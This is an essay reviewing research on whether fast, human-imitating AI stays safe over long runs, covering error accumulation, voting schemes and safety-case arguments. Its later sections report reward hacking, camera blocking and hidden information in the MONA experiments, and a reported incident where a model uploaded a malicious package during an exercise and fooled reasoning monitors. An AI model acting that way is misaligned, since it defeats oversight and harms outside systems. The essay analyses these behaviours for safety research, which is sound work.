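If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete, but then shows that real models do not follow the formula.

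Researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first word. But Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had an even chance of making a mistake within 15 turns when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

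To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the lower accuracy at turn 100 was, and larger models were no less affected. They suggest that a model trained to predict the likeliest continuation of a text will continue an error-filled text with more errors. People usually get better at a task with practice, so in this case a model that imitates text behaves less like a person as the run gets longer.

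Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each turn without looking back at those answers. In a separate test of how many numbers a model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432.

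*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that reasoning models, too, are less accurate when a larger share of their earlier output is wrong. This is weaker evidence about cause than the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, who changed the history and kept the problem the same. The 2026 paper compares answers as the models produced them, and a harder problem leads to more mistakes both early and late. Accuracy fell less after earlier mistakes when the models were writing code.

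Evidence from longer and more realistic tasks is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes 23,392 attempts at tasks by ten models. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 76% of short tasks but only 22% of long ones, compared with the 33% expected if its errors were independent. But average success across the ten models fell only from 76% to about 50%, while independent errors would have reduced it to 34%. Success may therefore fall faster than expected from independent errors only in particular models.

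*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors concentrate on a small number of important tokens. If all 1,000 tokens in a text carried an independent 1% risk of error, the text would almost never be fully correct. If only ten carried that risk and the rest carried none, it would be fully correct about 90% of the time.

Agents can also notice mistakes and undo them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as moving between clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed states, and finds that long-run survival depends mainly on how often the agent detects contamination and recovers. In *Odysseys* (2026), a test on realistic web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of tasks perfectly within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200. Its efficiency was about the same at both limits, so there was no sign that its work deteriorated after step 100.

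Researchers also disagree about whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a task. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that the risk is constant for each minute a human would need to do the task. Every agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the agent's chance of success. Ord concluded in 2026 that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

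*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual data, which compare success on tasks of different lengths, can't settle whether an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as a declining risk. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative, so Zhao analysed such attempts from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. For five leading models in one dataset, the results ruled out a risk that is constant or falling on average, under several assumptions that the data can't verify. In a newer dataset, the answer depended on how METR had estimated the time humans take to complete the tasks.

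### A million steps without an error

Errors do not have to accumulate over a long run if the system corrects them as it goes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

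The system completed every move correctly. It gave each move to a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which was given only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position. For each move, the system sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were too long or had the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning.

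Voting works because the chance that a wrong answer wins shrinks exponentially with the required lead. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins by a lead of *v* votes with probability

1 / (1 + [(1 − p)/p]^v).

With an error rate of one in 1,000, a system that takes a single answer per move has practically no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a run a thousand times longer needs only a slightly larger lead.

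This calculation assumes that the right answer is likelier than any wrong one at every step. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that this assumption fails for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces have to swap places by sliding and jumping. Most moves are easy, but OpenAI's o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time, and on those moves voting makes the wrong answer more likely to be selected. Solving the puzzle one move at a time failed beyond 11 pieces a side, or 143 moves, although a similar method had succeeded on a million moves of the other puzzle.

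Pushkin and Abbé's method has the model look eight moves ahead when its votes disagree, to check whether a move leads to trouble. With this method, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 pieces a side, which take 195 moves. Different models had difficulty with different moves, which suggests that a mixed group of models might catch errors that copies of a single model share.

Both puzzles have one right move at each step, but a human demonstrator's choices vary. If a programmer writes a test 90% of the time, an imitator that votes until one option leads by three writes it 99.9% of the time. Voting therefore adds about 0.1 nats of divergence from the programmer at each such choice, or about 100,000 nats over a million choices. This divergence makes rare actions rarer. An action with a one in a million chance in a single answer would win a two-way vote with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. But a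 bad habit that the programmer shows 60% of the time would rise to 77%, and a larger lead would make it almost certain.

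## Can many human-level steps reach results that no human reaches?

A fast system that makes no errors and chooses exactly as a person would at every step might still reach results sooner than any human, and it might reach results that no human ever would. People disagree mainly about the second possibility, but reaching results sooner is already enough to break a per-outcome bound.

### Sooner and never

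The mathematician Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years before announcing a proof in 1993. A perfect imitator of Wiles running at 1,000 times human speed would do seven years of thinking in 2.6 days.

Suppose Wiles began with a 50% chance of finding a proof within seven years, and a one in a million chance of finding it within 2.6 days. The imitator would have a 50% chance of finding it within 2.6 days, which is 500,000 times Wiles's chance by the same date. This breaks a per-outcome bound that lets the imitator be at most twice as likely as the human to find a proof by then, even though their policies are identical.

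The breach is temporary, because after seven years the real Wiles also has a 50% chance, and the imitator can be at most twice as likely to succeed. But a temporary lead can do lasting harm. If the result were a way to break a widely used cipher, whoever ran the imitator could read other people's messages for almost seven years before someone working at Wiles's pace caught up.

"Never" is ambiguous, because a person might fail to reach a result for lack of time or for lack of ability:

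| Subjective time the result takes | When the person reaches it | When a perfect imitator at 1,000 times the speed reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | After 7 years | After 2.6 days |
| 200 years | Never | After 73 days |
| No amount of time is enough | Never | Never |

A perfect imitator of a person can reach results that no human reaches in a lifetime, but only results that the person would reach with unlimited time. How much this limit rules out depends on how many results a human mind could never reach, however long it worked.

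### The argument from composition

If computers are a guide, there may be very few results that many human-level steps cannot reach. A processor can do only something trivial in one operation, such as adding two numbers or copying one to another place. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that even simpler operations are enough. At each step, a Turing machine reads one symbol on a tape, writes a symbol in its place, moves one square along and looks up in a fixed table what to do next. With a suitable table and enough tape and time, one such machine can carry out any computation that any computer can.

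Turing modelled his machine on a clerk working with pencil and paper, and a patient person can do everything it does. A system can therefore compute anything computable without ever taking a step beyond the clerk's abilities, so limiting the difficulty of each step does not limit the result.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second. A clerk could follow its program by hand, and would then play better than the champion without understanding chess. At ten minutes per position, however, the clerk would need about 685,000 years of nonstop work to reproduce three minutes of Deep Blue's computation. A clerk working at 1,000 times human speed would still need about 685 years to choose a move.

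Byrnes accepts the argument but considers it irrelevant in practice. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes grants that a language model can do anything in the "trivial sense" that it can emulate a Turing machine without understanding what the machine is doing.

The argument also assumes that the system has enough memory. Turing's clerk has unlimited paper and never loses a page. A thousand years of the programmer's code, at ten tokens per line, comes to about 125 million tokens, and the notes behind it could be many times longer. Nobody can keep all of that in mind, so the system has to know what to look up and when.

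More importantly, composition shows that some sequence of simple steps leads to the result, but not that the system would take it. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible programs of 1,000 bits. A system that tries them at random gains very little from speed, since working 1,000 times faster helps only about as much as knowing ten of the bits in advance. People do much better than random search because they have hunches about what is worth trying. A good imitator would share those hunches, but also people's limits. If a person would give up on a problem after a year, a perfect imitator running 1,000 times faster would give up after about nine hours.

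Finally, some steps depend on feedback from the world. Wiles drew on papers that other mathematicians published during those seven years, and a referee then found a gap that took about another year to repair. An imitator that worked for 2.6 days would have had almost none of this help. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is relatively fast. In mathematics, for example, AI agents are solving several of Paul Erdős's problems each month, including some that had been open for decades. This pattern is consistent with slow feedback holding fast systems back, though quick checking also makes models easier to train.

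### A dog's mind at high speed

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, doubted in a 1993 essay that speed alone would achieve much. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought a human mind on faster hardware would be superhuman only in a weak sense, and that a mind that was also better than a human one would differ profoundly from one that was only faster.

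The composition argument can explain the dog's failure. A dog cannot reliably follow a table of written instructions or keep notes, so its steps do not build on one another as the clerk's do. More steps help only if they meet some minimum standard, which human steps do. It is harder to tell whether there is a second threshold above human level, so that some ideas are as far beyond a person as algebra is beyond a dog. By the composition argument, a person could still carry out the computation behind such an idea, but perhaps without understanding it, like the clerk playing Deep Blue's moves.

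History offers some evidence that many human-level steps can produce large advances. People 30,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, and their descendants invented writing, algebra and quantum mechanics. Dogs have lived alongside people for at least half that time and have made no such progress. But human progress took billions of people, with new generations and constant feedback from the world, so it is better evidence about what a civilization can do than about what one person's mind could do in 30,000 subjective years.

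### Whether an imitator can keep learning

Byrnes doubts that a model trained purely by imitation would get even as far as the person it copies. The model can learn what a person knows before and after a month of study, but Byrnes thinks it cannot learn how the person gets from one to the other, at least not well enough to do the same in a new field. If a model learns from the diaries of 1,000 people who spend a month on the same branch of mathematics, Byrnes expects it to learn the mathematics and the usual misconceptions, but not how to develop a branch that nobody has invented. If this is right, a long run stalls once the system has used up the ideas it started with.

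Wyeth replied that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person has to learn too. On this view, today's models stall because they imitate people poorly over long periods. Wyeth proposed training a system only to imitate, but using a model that can keep changing while it runs, as a person's brain does. Developers would first need a good general method for continual learning, a problem Wyeth acknowledged was unsolved. Wyeth expected a solution for other AI agents would probably also work for imitators.

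Byrnes answered with an analogy to AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero plays against itself, consults its neural network thousands of times to choose each move, and adjusts the network in the light of the results, over tens of millions of games. Copying a finished AlphaZero is easy. Byrnes's question was whether one could copy its ability to improve, and proposed the following test:

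1. Train AlphaZero at chess until it reaches a rating of 2500, about the level of a grandmaster, and stop.
2. Train another network on the complete record of how AlphaZero improved from zero to 2500.
3. Freeze that network, and see whether it can continue the improvement to 3500 just by running.

A player rated 3500 would expect to score about 99.7% against one rated 2500, so the network would have to go far beyond anything in its training data. Byrnes was sure it would fail, and Wyeth at first agreed. Byrnes then asked why imitation could continue the progress of human science if it couldn't continue AlphaZero's progress at chess. Wyeth answered that a future imitation learner could do both if it had access to the game and played about as many games as AlphaZero would have.

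Byrnes argues that such a system would no longer be imitating. The only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm produces after millions of steps is to run it for that many steps, and the improvement then comes from the algorithm. Wyeth saw no reason in principle why a system could not learn by imitation to run the algorithm. The analogy is strong evidence that a frozen network won't improve indefinitely, but it doesn't settle whether a system that changes as it runs could learn from people how to change.

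The answer matters for safety as well as ability. Byrnes gave the example of an agent that learns to play Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning from its score, it will soon stop being kind. For science, Byrnes imagined sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for thousands of subjective years. To make progress like humanity's, they would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. Errors would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right, but if they kept whatever worked, Byrnes expects that the pursuit of results would gradually replace what they had learned from people.

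One commenter objected that people also judge ideas by whether they work, and that social instincts keep most people from becoming ruthless. A faithful imitator might inherit those instincts along with the ability to invent. Byrnes thinks this describes a good imitation of human learning but doesn't explain how to build one.

Byrnes has suggested a more direct test. Developers would remove everything about linear algebra from a model's training data, give the trained model textbooks on the subject, and ask it questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicted that the model would fail, because the concepts depend on one another and it would have to make sense of them again for every token it wrote. The commenter who thought that a model could learn to write useful notes for itself agreed that the models of the time would fail, but did not agree that later ones had to. Nobody had run the experiment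 at the time.

The same commenter pointed out that much of AI research may need few new concepts, because many easy discoveries can still be made with existing ones. An imitator that eventually stalls could therefore make those discoveries years before people would. Even if Byrnes is right about learning, a fast imitator could exceed a per-outcome bound before it stalls.

### Chess models that outplay the players they copied

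The best-known experiment on imitators that surpass their demonstrators is *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which trained small language models to predict the next character in records of online chess games. The models received no board or statement of the rules, and training did not reward them for winning. The researchers limited each model's data to games by players below a certain rating, then measured its strength in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

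| Highest-rated players in the training data | Model's approximate rating at its best setting |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1500 |
| 1300 | 1500 |
| 1500 | No clear improvement on 1500 |

A player rated 1500 would expect to score about 95% against one rated 1000. The gain depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of one, the model picks each move as often as it predicts the players would. Near zero, it almost always picks the move to which it gives the highest probability.

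Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, exact imitation can't beat the best demonstrator. A model that copies a group of players exactly has an average score equal to the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's. Choosing the most likely move works better because it resembles a majority vote. Suppose that in a difficult position each player finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of many different mistakes. An exact imitator also finds the right move 40% of the time, but a model that always picks the most likely move finds it every time.

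The improvement came mostly from a small share of positions. Stockfish's average estimate of the chance of winning rose only from 37.8% to 40.0%. The model trained on players up to 1500 probably failed to improve because stronger players make less varied mistakes, so a vote among them corrects less. The researchers found that moves were less varied in the data from stronger players.

These models did not stay within a tight per-step bound. In the example, always choosing the right move diverges from the players by 0.9 nats at that step. The experiment therefore shows that a system can surpass its demonstrators by departing from them in helpful ways, which is different from reaching new results through many faithful steps. The models also did not surpass people in general, since many people have ratings above 1500. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model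 could devise solutions that a human expert could not.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could combine what different people know. They generated text from simulated experts who each knew only part of a fictional world. When the experts made independent mistakes, a model trained on text from 100 of them answered over 80% of questions correctly, although each expert knew only 20% of the facts. When each expert wrote mostly about a speciality, a model could reach almost perfect accuracy even if no expert knew more than 1% of the facts.

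The researchers then asked questions that none of the experts could have answered, because each required one fact from each of two specialities. A billion-parameter model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote down the intermediate fact before answering, it got more than 60% right.

This is closer to what composition is supposed to achieve, because some expert could have taken each written step, but no single expert could have taken them all. Still, two of the experts could have found the answer by talking to each other. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover discovering new skills, which is what Byrnes expects imitators to fail at.

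### A search by 950 agents

A more recent case, from real science, is Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026), which announced that Claude agents had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes.

Today's leading models, including Claude, learn by reinforcement as well as imitation, and reinforcement teaches them, among other things, to reason for longer before they answer. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about pure imitators. They can show what a very large number of manageable steps adds up to, but not whether imitation alone would have produced those steps.

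The agents were looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to the Chinese news report *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), about 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours and used about 210 million tokens. They narrowed nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidates, and then to 20. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats while reading the raw DNA next to an odd enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. It compared the repeats with known families, counted them, searched the literature and passed the finding to people for review.

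*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) explains why such finds are rare. Ordinary software finds only the features its authors thought of in advance. A human expert can spot other oddities, but can't read through databases of billions of protein sequences. At ten minutes each, an expert working full-time would need about 15 weeks to examine 3,500 candidates and about 17 years to examine 200,000 enzymes. An expert could notice a row of repeats, so the agents' advantage was mostly in how much they could examine.

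That advantage came more from the number of agents than from their speed. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, or roughly ten working years, but no agent worked for longer than 21 hours. Each used about three tokens per second on average. The result is therefore evidence about many short runs in parallel, but has little bearing on whether one mind could make progress for centuries.

Whether the agents found anything new is also disputed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that a Copenhagen biologist's team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The biologist, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude, according to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying,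 and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

If Mestre is right that the findings match, people had already reached this result, so it can't be an example of a result no human would reach. It could still be an example of agents reaching a result in far less calendar time, if they did not rely on the earlier work. If people also guided the search closely, they supplied much of the direction that the composition argument leaves out.

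Laboratory testing took longer than the search. Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) reported that people did all the laboratory work, and that in late September Anthropic's own experts still did not know what the enzyme system does. In mid-November, eight weeks after the announcement, Omics! Omics!'s *Anyone, Anywhere Can Be An Experimental Biochemist* (2026) reported that tests at Ginkgo, a biotechnology company, had shown that several of the predicted enzymes were active. Running the agents 1,000 times faster would have cut the search from 21 hours to 76 seconds but brought the laboratory results forward by less than a day.

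## Which bound each kind of safety argument needs

Someone who calls an AI system safe because it acts like a human may mean that it couldn't do serious harm, that it wouldn't, that a person would stop it, or that harm is too unlikely to matter. These arguments need different bounds, so speed weakens some of them more than others.

Industries such as nuclear power and aviation set out arguments of this kind in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapt the practice to advanced AI. They compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for its safety (deference). They list imitation of a human as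 a property that could make a system trustworthy, not as evidence of inability.

By their definition, a safety case has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a *deployment window* is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. The window is measured in calendar time, so the conclusion is about what happens by a certain date, even if the premises are about steps or runs. At 1,000 times human speed, a three-month window contains 250 subjective years.

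### Inability: it cannot, because no human can

The argument from inability has two premises:

1. No human can bring about a certain outcome, such as breaking a widely used cipher.
2. The system can do nothing that a human can't do.

It follows that the system can't bring about the outcome, provided "can" means the same thing in both premises. The evidence for the first premise is that nobody has done this in an ordinary working life. Imitation supports the second premise only for a human who has had as much subjective time as the system. Because the premises assume different amounts of time, the argument needs a per-outcome bound, which imitation doesn't provide for a system that runs much faster than people.

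Developers who make inability arguments therefore test what a system can do instead of pointing to how it learned. In the case Clymer and colleagues describe, a red team of experts who play the attacker lists the ways the system or its users could cause the harm. The team then designs safe *proxy tasks* that anyone capable of the harm should be able to do. The system must fail these tasks even after developers train it on human demonstrations of them, and it must remain incapable for the whole deployment window. The red team must also be about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the system and its users are.

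*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works this out for cyberattacks. In its main example, the developer has to show that the AI can't help a person without technical skills find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The proxy tasks are hacking exercises that require retrieving hidden text, and the pass marks are based on how well people at each skill level do without the AI.

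A pass mark of this kind measures skill, but a fast system can make up for a lack of skill with more attempts. Suppose an unskilled attacker has a one in 100,000 chance of breaking into a target in an eight-hour day. Over three months, or about 60 working days, the attacker's chance is 0.06%. A system with the same skill that runs nonstop at 1,000 times the speed can make 270,000 such attempts in 90 days, which gives it a 93% chance if the attempts are independent and the target doesn't slow them down. An exercise that allows one subjective day per attempt would give the attacker and the system the same score. Goemans and colleagues leave larger-scale and more frequent attacks to further research.

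*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), reports the same problem in a trial safety case for a fictional company that makes robots for shared workplaces and wants an AI agent to write their software. The researchers started from a published Google DeepMind argument that an agent under oversight can't do severe harm unless it is as stealthy as the stealthiest people. Among other objections, they say that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond, even if its stealth is poor, and that it gets more chances to act than an employee does. They rate the objection about response time as severe and unresolved. In a future version, they would drop the inability argument and rely on controls.

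Other work on safety cases predicts that inability arguments will fail even without a speedup. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early cases to rely on them but systems to eventually cross the dangerous thresholds. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) adds that control arguments will fail too once systems approach expert level, leaving only arguments from trustworthiness. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability, and some developers have been unable to rule out dangerous biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their own models.

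Speed makes the tests harder to run. The red team would have to let a system work on the proxy tasks for three months to find out directly what it can do in a three-month window. A shorter test requires extrapolation. For large groups of AI systems, Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring how the quality of dangerous research changes as the number of copies rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. A red team could do the same with subjective time and see whether success levels off after a subjective month or keeps climbing. More copies also change the standard of comparison from a single human to a large organization, because a thousand copies could do whatever a large organization can do. Premise 1 would then have to be that no organization can bring about the outcome.

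An inability argument still holds after a speedup when the harm depends on something that doesn't speed up. If 90% of a project consists of waiting for cultures to grow in a laboratory, a system that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes the project only 1.11 times as fast. The argument then doesn't depend on the system's likeness to a human, and it would hold equally well for an alien intelligence that had to use the same laboratory.

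### Disposition: it would not, because no human would

An argument from disposition starts from the premises that the person the system imitates would not do the harm in those circumstances, and that the system does what that person would do. It concludes that the system would not do the harm, even if it could. Cohen and Hutter's premise about accepting extinction is of this kind. Their other premise, about total control, is a premise about inability if nobody has ever taken total control because nobody could.

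The bound has to cover the whole run, because small departures can add up. Imitation provides only part of such a bound. Ordinary training limits the divergence in the less useful direction, and the pessimistic imitator's guarantee covers only increasingly rare events as the run gets longer.

The argument is strongest for acts that people never commit, since a finite divergence rules those out at any speed and with any number of copies. Acts that people commit rarely become more likely in a given year as speed and the number of copies increase. Suppose that one programmer in 1,000 deliberately destroys an employer's data at some point in a 40-year career. A perfect imitator running at 1,000 times human speed does 25 careers' worth of work in a calendar year, so its chance of deliberately destroying data that year is about 2.5%. With 1,000 such imitators, the operator should expect about 25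 cases a year.

The fact that something has never happened can put an upper limit on its probability, but can't show that the probability is zero. If ten million programmers have each worked for ten years without committing a certain act, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below three in 100 million per person per year. A thousand copies running at 1,000 times human speed live through a million subjective years in each calendar year, so the programmers' record is consistent with a risk of up to 3% per calendar year. An advocate who claims the act would never happen also needs a reason why people wouldn't do it, such as the fact that it would kill everyone they love.

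That reason also has to apply to people in the system's circumstances. Clymer and colleagues list ways a system that behaves well in tests can go wrong later, and two of them closely fit an accelerated imitator. Its preferences could shift too slowly for a short test to reveal, or it could meet temptations the test environment didn't contain, as modern people met drugs their ancestors never had. For slow drift, they recommend gradually lengthening runs and watching for an increase in misbehaviour.

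They also suggest that a person might still trust a friend who began thinking twice as fast, but that it is hard to predict what a hundredfold speedup would do to someone. They would have more confidence in a system that reached 100 times its original speed through many small increases, if developers could show at every stage that it wasn't pretending to be safe. They rate this argument as moderately strong at best and note that nobody has studied it experimentally.

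Increasing the speed gradually helps, but less than the number of stages suggests. Ten doublings take a system from human speed to 1,024 times human speed. If operators watch the system for a month at each speed before doubling it, the last month of testing, at 512 times human speed, covers about 42 subjective years. To run it at full speed for a month, they then have to trust it for only twice as long as they have already observed. But a year at full speed covers 1,024 subjective years, about 24 times the longest unbroken run in the tests. To keep each run within the tested length, the operators would have to restart the system about every two weeks.

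Using copies of one person makes sabotage less likely, but the copies fail together. A firm that hires 1,000 programmers at random, when one in 1,000 would sabotage it, has a 63% chance of hiring at least one saboteur. The saboteur then has hundreds of honest colleagues who may notice. If the firm instead runs 1,000 copies of one randomly chosen programmer, the chance of any sabotage is only 0.1%, but if one copy is a saboteur, they all are. Clymer and colleagues put much of their hope in arrangements where several AI systems would have to misbehave at once to cause a catastrophe. Such arrangements protect against independent failures, so they offer little protection when the systems are copies of one person.

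### Step review: a person can approve each step

Here a person checks each action before it takes effect. The argument runs as follows:

1. A competent reviewer has to approve every step.
2. The reviewer rejects any harmful step.
3. Serious harm always requires at least one step that is recognizably harmful.

If all three hold, no serious harm occurs, and a bound on each step is enough. The protection comes from the reviewer, so the bound doesn't have to be on likeness to a human. Imitation helps by producing steps that a human reviewer can follow.

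The third premise is the weak one. It holds for an agent that might delete a database, because the deletion is a single command, but it fails for the insulin controller discussed earlier, because each dose was only slightly too low and a reviewer could approve any one of them.

In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described when reviewing individual decisions is enough. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. People then care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Overseers can judge decisions afterwards and correct the system as it goes, because although a few bad decisions will get through, none will be disastrous.

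Whether a situation is low-stakes depends on how much the system can do before anyone corrects it. Suppose a company needs one day to notice a bad pattern and retrain. A human programmer writes 50 lines in that time, and a system working the same hours at 1,000 times the speed writes 50,000. A task that was low-stakes for the programmer is no longer low-stakes for the system if 50,000 bad lines could do lasting damage. Running a thousand copies at human speed has the same effect. Running a system for longer doesn't raise the stakes, as long as the corrections keep coming and the damage from uncorrected steps doesn't build up.

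Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether step-by-step approval can prevent harmful plans that span several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for rewards that arrive later, so an agent can learn to prepare a trick in one step and profit from it in another. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) removed this incentive in *MONA*. They trained each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looked for the future:

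ordinary training: reward now + all later rewards
MONA: reward now + overseer's approval of this step

The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, an overseer judged the tests separately, and the model kept writing useful ones. In the second, a model summarized a loan application and then made the decision, under a reward that favoured biased decisions. The ordinary agent learned to hide information in the summary that it wasn't supposed to pass on, but the MONA agent did not. In the third, a small grid world, an agent could push a box in front of a camera and then collect extra reward unseen. The ordinary agent blocked the camera, while the MONA agent did the job as intended.

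The overseers only had to withhold approval from steps with no visible purpose, even if they didn't recognize the trick. The agent had nothing to gain from a set-up that earned no approval. However, under MONA the agent can plan only as far ahead as the overseer can judge, and it can still use a trick that fits within a single step.

The MONA experiments are good evidence that step review can stop an agent from assembling a harmful plan out of individually harmless steps, but weaker evidence about harm that accumulates by accident, which needs no incentive. The language-model tasks had only two stages, so they are little evidence about a run of millions of steps. Accidental accumulation is the main problem left for a pure imitator, because it never had the incentive that MONA removes.

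The second premise, that reviewers reject harmful steps, also weakens as the number of steps grows. In *Claude “Hacked” My Website (But It Didn’t Go Rogue)*, Furze cites Anthropic data showing that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, as Furze grants, but a rate that high suggests that many people approve without reading. At 1,000 times human speed, one person couldn't read everything thoroughly anyway. At ten seconds a line, a reviewer can read 2,880 lines in an eight-hour day, so reviewing 50,000 lines in a day would take about 17 people.

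AI reviewers could keep up, but what they catch depends on how much of the run they see. In September 2026, Anthropic analysed an incident in which its model Claude Mythos 5, during a hacking exercise that was supposed to be offline, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were a simulation. When Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's reasoning, the reasoning persuaded them too, and they missed the incident. But fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system when Anthropic showed them single outputs from the run without what came before. A reviewer who sees one step at a time can miss harm that builds up, but can also notice a danger that the system has convinced itself isn't real. Combining reviewers who see single steps with reviewers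 who see the whole run would catch more than using either kind alone.

### Rare failure: harm is very unlikely per action

One safety argument is that serious harm is unlikely because any one action has only a tiny chance of causing it. The argument makes no claim about human abilities or motives, but it leaves out how many actions the system takes. It therefore needs a bound on the rate of serious harm per year.

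Suppose that each step has a 10⁻¹¹ chance of causing a disaster. A person who takes one step per second for 2,000 working hours takes 7.2 million steps a year. The yearly risk is

1 − (1 − 10⁻¹¹)^7,200,000 ≈ 0.007%.

A system that runs nonstop at 1,000 times that speed takes about 31.5 billion steps a year, and its yearly risk is

1 − (1 − 10⁻¹¹)^31,500,000,000 ≈ 27%.

Speed contributes a factor of 1,000, and running around the clock contributes another 4.4. With 1,000 copies, the operator should expect a disaster about every 28 hours. A longer run adds years of exposure but doesn't raise the yearly risk unless mistakes become more frequent over time.

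To bring the system's yearly risk down to the person's, the developer would have to cut the chance per step to about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Testing alone would need about 42,000 years of failure-free operation at the system's speed to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is that low. Because the system is fast, it could confirm the original rate of 10⁻¹¹ in about nine and a half years, or in three and a half days with 1,000 copies, while a person would need about 42,000 years. But these tests count only if they resemble the situations the system will meet in use.

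Safety engineers already distinguish the two ways of stating a failure rate. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets one kind of limit for a system that has to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown at a chemical plant, and another for a system that acts more often or continuously. The limit for the rarely used system is a probability of dangerous failure per demand, and for the other it is a rate of dangerous failures per hour:

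| Safety integrity level | Rarely used: failures per demand | Frequent or continuous use: failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (strictest) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

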